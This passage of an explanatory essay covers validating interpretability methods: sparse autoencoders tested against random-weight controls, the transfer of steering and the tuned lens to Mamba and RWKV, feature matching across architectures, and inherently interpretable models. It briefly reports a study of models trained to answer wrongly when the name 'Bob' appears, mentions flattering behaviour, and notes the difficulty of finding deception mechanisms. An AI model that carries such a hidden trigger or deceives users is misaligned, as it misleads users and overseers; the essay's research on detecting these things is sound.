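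A second group of researchers blames the trouble on a lack of controls and thinks newer methods lack them too. The main example is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large set of units called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each latent stands for one recognisable concept.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A larger language model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to judge whether words marked in other texts activated that latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random copies overlapped, and scores fell to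 about chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. In the smallest models, the random copies scored lower than the trained ones.

A random transformer still gives the same word the same starting vector each time, so an SAE can easily find a latent that fires on "Tuesday", and the description "fires on Tuesday" is correct. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

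$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which is expected if later layers represent more abstract features, but it stayed low in the random copies. A suitable measure can therefore distinguish trained models from random ones, and the problem is more with the usual scores than with SAEs. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may be describing a random network faithfully, because the network still passes on the structure of its input. Guided backpropagation recovers photographs from random CNNs for a similar reason.

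*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. Each latent has an activation pattern, which determines when it fires, and a direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. One baseline kept the directions random throughout training, and another kept the activation patterns random. A third let the directions move, but only within a fixed angle of their random starting points.

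| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score for written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing what the model says about a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines are not entirely random, because the rest of each SAE still learns. In the third one, a direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, so training can change about a third of its squared length. The comparison still shows that a high score is poor evidence that the SAE has found the right directions.

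A test with known answers supports this. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, with about 20 active at a time. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

### What a dead salmon has to do with it

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some of its brain regions seemed to respond, because a standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Parts of the untrained network correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this from the network's activations with some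 success.

The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher runs the same analysis on $B$ randomised networks and counts the number $k$ that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is then

$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is $1/21$, or about 0.048, which is just enough for the usual 5% threshold.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also distinguishes four kinds of failure, and the older record has examples of each.

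| Kind of failure | Example from saliency maps and attention |
|---|---|
| The estimate varies with the random seed or the sample | Two copies of Inception v3 give different maps for the same X-ray |
| No explanation of the permitted form fits | Fixed word scores cannot add up to a transformer's output |
| Several explanations fit equally well | Different attention weights give the same output |
| The method measures something other than what people claim | Guided backpropagation redraws the image |

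Ordinary statistics deals with variation between seeds, and randomised networks expose many mismatched claims, but neither helps when several explanations fit equally well. In that case, the paper recommends either allowing fewer kinds of explanation or running more tests on the network. In the earlier example of three words with states 1, 0.5 and 0, weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give an output of 0.5. If a researcher changes the second state to 0 and holds the weights fixed, the output should stay at 0.5 under the first set and fall to 0 under the second. Running the network once with this change rules out at least one of the two sets.

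Better controls would have prevented a good deal of confusion, but they must be designed carefully. Black pixels and absolute values made integrated gradients look insensitive to the weights, and noise made the plain gradient look better than it was. Comparison with a randomised network might not reveal Grad-CAM's problem on EfficientViT either, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong place. The paper calls beating a random network a low bar.

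### Methods that carried over

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, in which Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three techniques developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, two modern recurrent designs.

The first technique, steering, changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. The vector is the difference between the average activation $h$ when the model's answer shows a behaviour $z$ and when it does not:

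$$v=\mathbb E[h\mid z]-\mathbb E[h\mid \text{not }z]$$

Steering worked on the recurrent models, though often less strongly than on transformers. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. For some behaviours, such as flattering the user, it had almost no effect on either model. Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because they compress all earlier input into one state. Adding a vector to that state worked, but combining it with ordinary steering helped only slightly.

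The tuned lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. In both architectures, each layer adds an update to a running vector:

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

The tuned lens replaces the layers after layer $\ell$ with a learned linear map, $A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell$, and passes the result to the model's own output layer. It needs only $h_\ell$, the vector passed from layer to layer, and does not depend on attention, so Paulo and colleagues predicted that it would transfer to Mamba and RWKV. In both, as in transformers, the predictions got steadily better with depth.

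They also trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Simple classifiers trained only on activations from "Alice" questions could still recover the right answer on "Bob" questions, in both Mamba and the transformer.

These successes vary in strength. Steering changes what the model does, so researchers can observe its effect directly. The lens and the classifiers show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A method can therefore transfer to a new architecture and keep the weakness it had on the old one.

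Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish transferring a method from transferring a conclusion. Most mechanistic research has covered only CNNs for images and two families of text transformers, so researchers often can't tell which findings are specific to an architecture. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, report varying success with other techniques on Mamba, RWKV and models that combine images and text. They also describe a difficulty with transformers that have mixture-of-experts layers, as many current language models do. These layers send each token to a few of many small subnetworks. If a researcher alters an activation to measure its effect, later layers may send tokens to different subnetworks, so the measurement combines the effects of both changes. Researchers can choose whether to hold the selection of subnetworks constant, a choice similar to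 the one they faced with attention weights.

### Do Mamba and Pythia learn the same features?

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, make a stronger claim about conclusions. They trained an SAE on a small Mamba model, took an existing one for a small Pythia transformer, and recorded where each latent fired in 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each Mamba latent $m$ they found the Pythia latent $p$ with the largest Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of tokens where both fire by the number where at least one does:

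$$J(m,p)=\frac{|a_m\cap a_p|}{|a_m\cup a_p|}$$

Researchers report that 99.98% of Mamba's latents align strongly with a latent in Pythia, a transformer, and infer that methods made for transformers probably transfer to Mamba with high fidelity.

The percentage depends on a low threshold. Nagaraj and colleagues count an overlap above 0.35 as strong, a value they took from the data, and the best match was only 0.41. If two latents fire equally often, an overlap of 0.41 means that about 58% of the tokens that activate one also activate the other. Whether that is more than chance depends on how often the latents fire. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 1% of tokens would overlap by about 0.005, but two that each fire on half of all tokens would overlap by 0.33. Nagaraj and colleagues concede that they had no chance distribution for comparison.

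The two dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 latents for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. A larger dictionary offers more chances of a good match, and a smaller one may have to combine unrelated patterns in one latent. This weakens another of the researchers' findings, that one Mamba latent fires on web addresses, hyphens and times while its closest Pythia latent fires only after times in tables. They take this as a possible sign of Mamba's limited memory, but acknowledge that dictionary size could contribute.

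The results of Heap and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison between Mamba and transformers with untrained models as a control. Both models split text into the same tokens, and SAEs find latents for single tokens even in random transformers, so two untrained models might also match quite well. Until somebody runs this control, the comparison is weak evidence that Mamba and transformers learn the same concepts.

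### Training a model for faithful attributions

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue for changing the models. They say that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it does not push models to develop the structure that explanation methods later look for. The paper's last author, Julius Adebayo, led the 2018 randomisation tests.

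They require two things of a faithful attribution. It must predict how the output changes when someone intervenes, within a tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta\ell_y-\hat\Delta\ell_y|\le\xi$$

Here $\Delta\ell_y$ is the measured change in the score of output $y$, and $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ is the change that the attribution implies. The intervention must also be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. Blanking out a word usually fails this requirement, because ordinary language models are not trained on text with blanks.

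Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, meets it by learning to fill in masked words. Masking a word to measure its importance then gives the model an input of a familiar kind. The model also computes each output score as a sum of contributions from named concepts, plus a remainder $\rho$ that no concept explains:

$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller masked and ordinary next-word models, the loss from adding the concept layer did not grow with scale. HiT, the vision transformer that builds its map into its output, had a more noticeable loss of accuracy.

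The guarantee is narrower than the word "interpretable" suggests, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. For a single word, the attribution is defined as the measured effect of masking it, so the two always agree. But if either of two words is enough to produce an answer, masking only one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero even though masking both would change the answer. The sum over concepts is exact, but an ordinary stack of transformer layers still computes those concepts from the words. A concept can also encode information that its label doesn't mention. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, which an auditor of hiring software would want to know.

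Training a model for attribution removes one common objection to masking, but only if its developers choose to train it that way. Auditors of existing models still need methods that can be applied after training.

### The extrapolator's circle

To carry a result over from one population to another, a researcher has to know that the two are alike in the respects that matter. But learning this may require studying the second population so closely that the researcher finds the answer there directly, without needing the first. Philosophers of science know this problem from medicine and economics, and an auditor faces it when taking a method from an old architecture to a new one. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, applies it to research on language models.

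For example, a Grad-CAM map of a new vision network is trustworthy only if each cell of the last grid still represents its own part of the image and the method weights the cells sensibly. A researcher could check this by covering each part of the image in turn and measuring the effect on the class score. But those measurements already form an importance map, so Grad-CAM would have saved no work.

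Steel's solution is to compare the two mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Scientists can judge which animal is the better guide to humans by comparing how the three species break the poison down, without exposing people to it. Late stages are especially useful to compare because any earlier difference that matters should still be visible there.

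Neural networks suit this approach better than most subjects because researchers can read and alter every operation in the code. For Grad-CAM on EfficientViT, linear attention is a likely difference, based on the code. A researcher could cover one corner of a photograph and see which cells of the last grid change. If cells all over the grid change as much as those in that corner, one of Grad-CAM's assumptions does not hold. This test needs two forward passes per photograph and no full importance map.

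### Checks that cost less than full validation

Several other checks need about as little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some randomised controls, such as randomising a single block or randomly rotating a layer's activations, need no retraining and at most one extra forward pass.

| Check | Approximate cost | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read the architecture | No runs | Guided backpropagation without ReLUs, or rollout without a classification token |
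| Add up the scores | One backward pass | Scores that are not shares of the output |
| Make a map for another class | One more backward pass | A map that ignores the class |
| Randomise one block and repeat | One forward and one backward pass | A map that ignores what the block learned |
| Cover each patch in a sample of images | 196 forward passes per image for ViT-B/16 | A poor ranking of the patches |

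The first four checks can expose a broken assumption, but a map that passes them isn't necessarily faithful. In transformers, gradient times input produces scores that don't sum to the model's output, yet they rank words by importance fairly well, so a failed check matters only for some uses.

Covering patches is more informative, and using only a sample of images limits the computation. It takes 196 forward passes per image, or 19,600 for 100 images and 196 million for a million. If Grad-CAM agrees with the measurements on the sample, an engineer can use it for the remaining images at roughly one forward and one backward pass each. This means extrapolating between images on the same network, which is safer than extrapolating from one architecture to another. The measurements are also flawed, because covering patches makes the images unnatural.

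The sample also has to contain the feature being checked. If none of the 100 X-rays has a hospital tag, the check cannot show whether the method would highlight one. The same limit applies to searches for rare and dangerous behaviour in language models. Barez and colleagues warn that an SAE is only a stand-in for the model it describes, so a researcher who finds no mechanism for deception in the SAE cannot conclude that the model has none. Checking the SAE on examples of the model deceiving someone would help, but the researcher would first need to obtain those examples.
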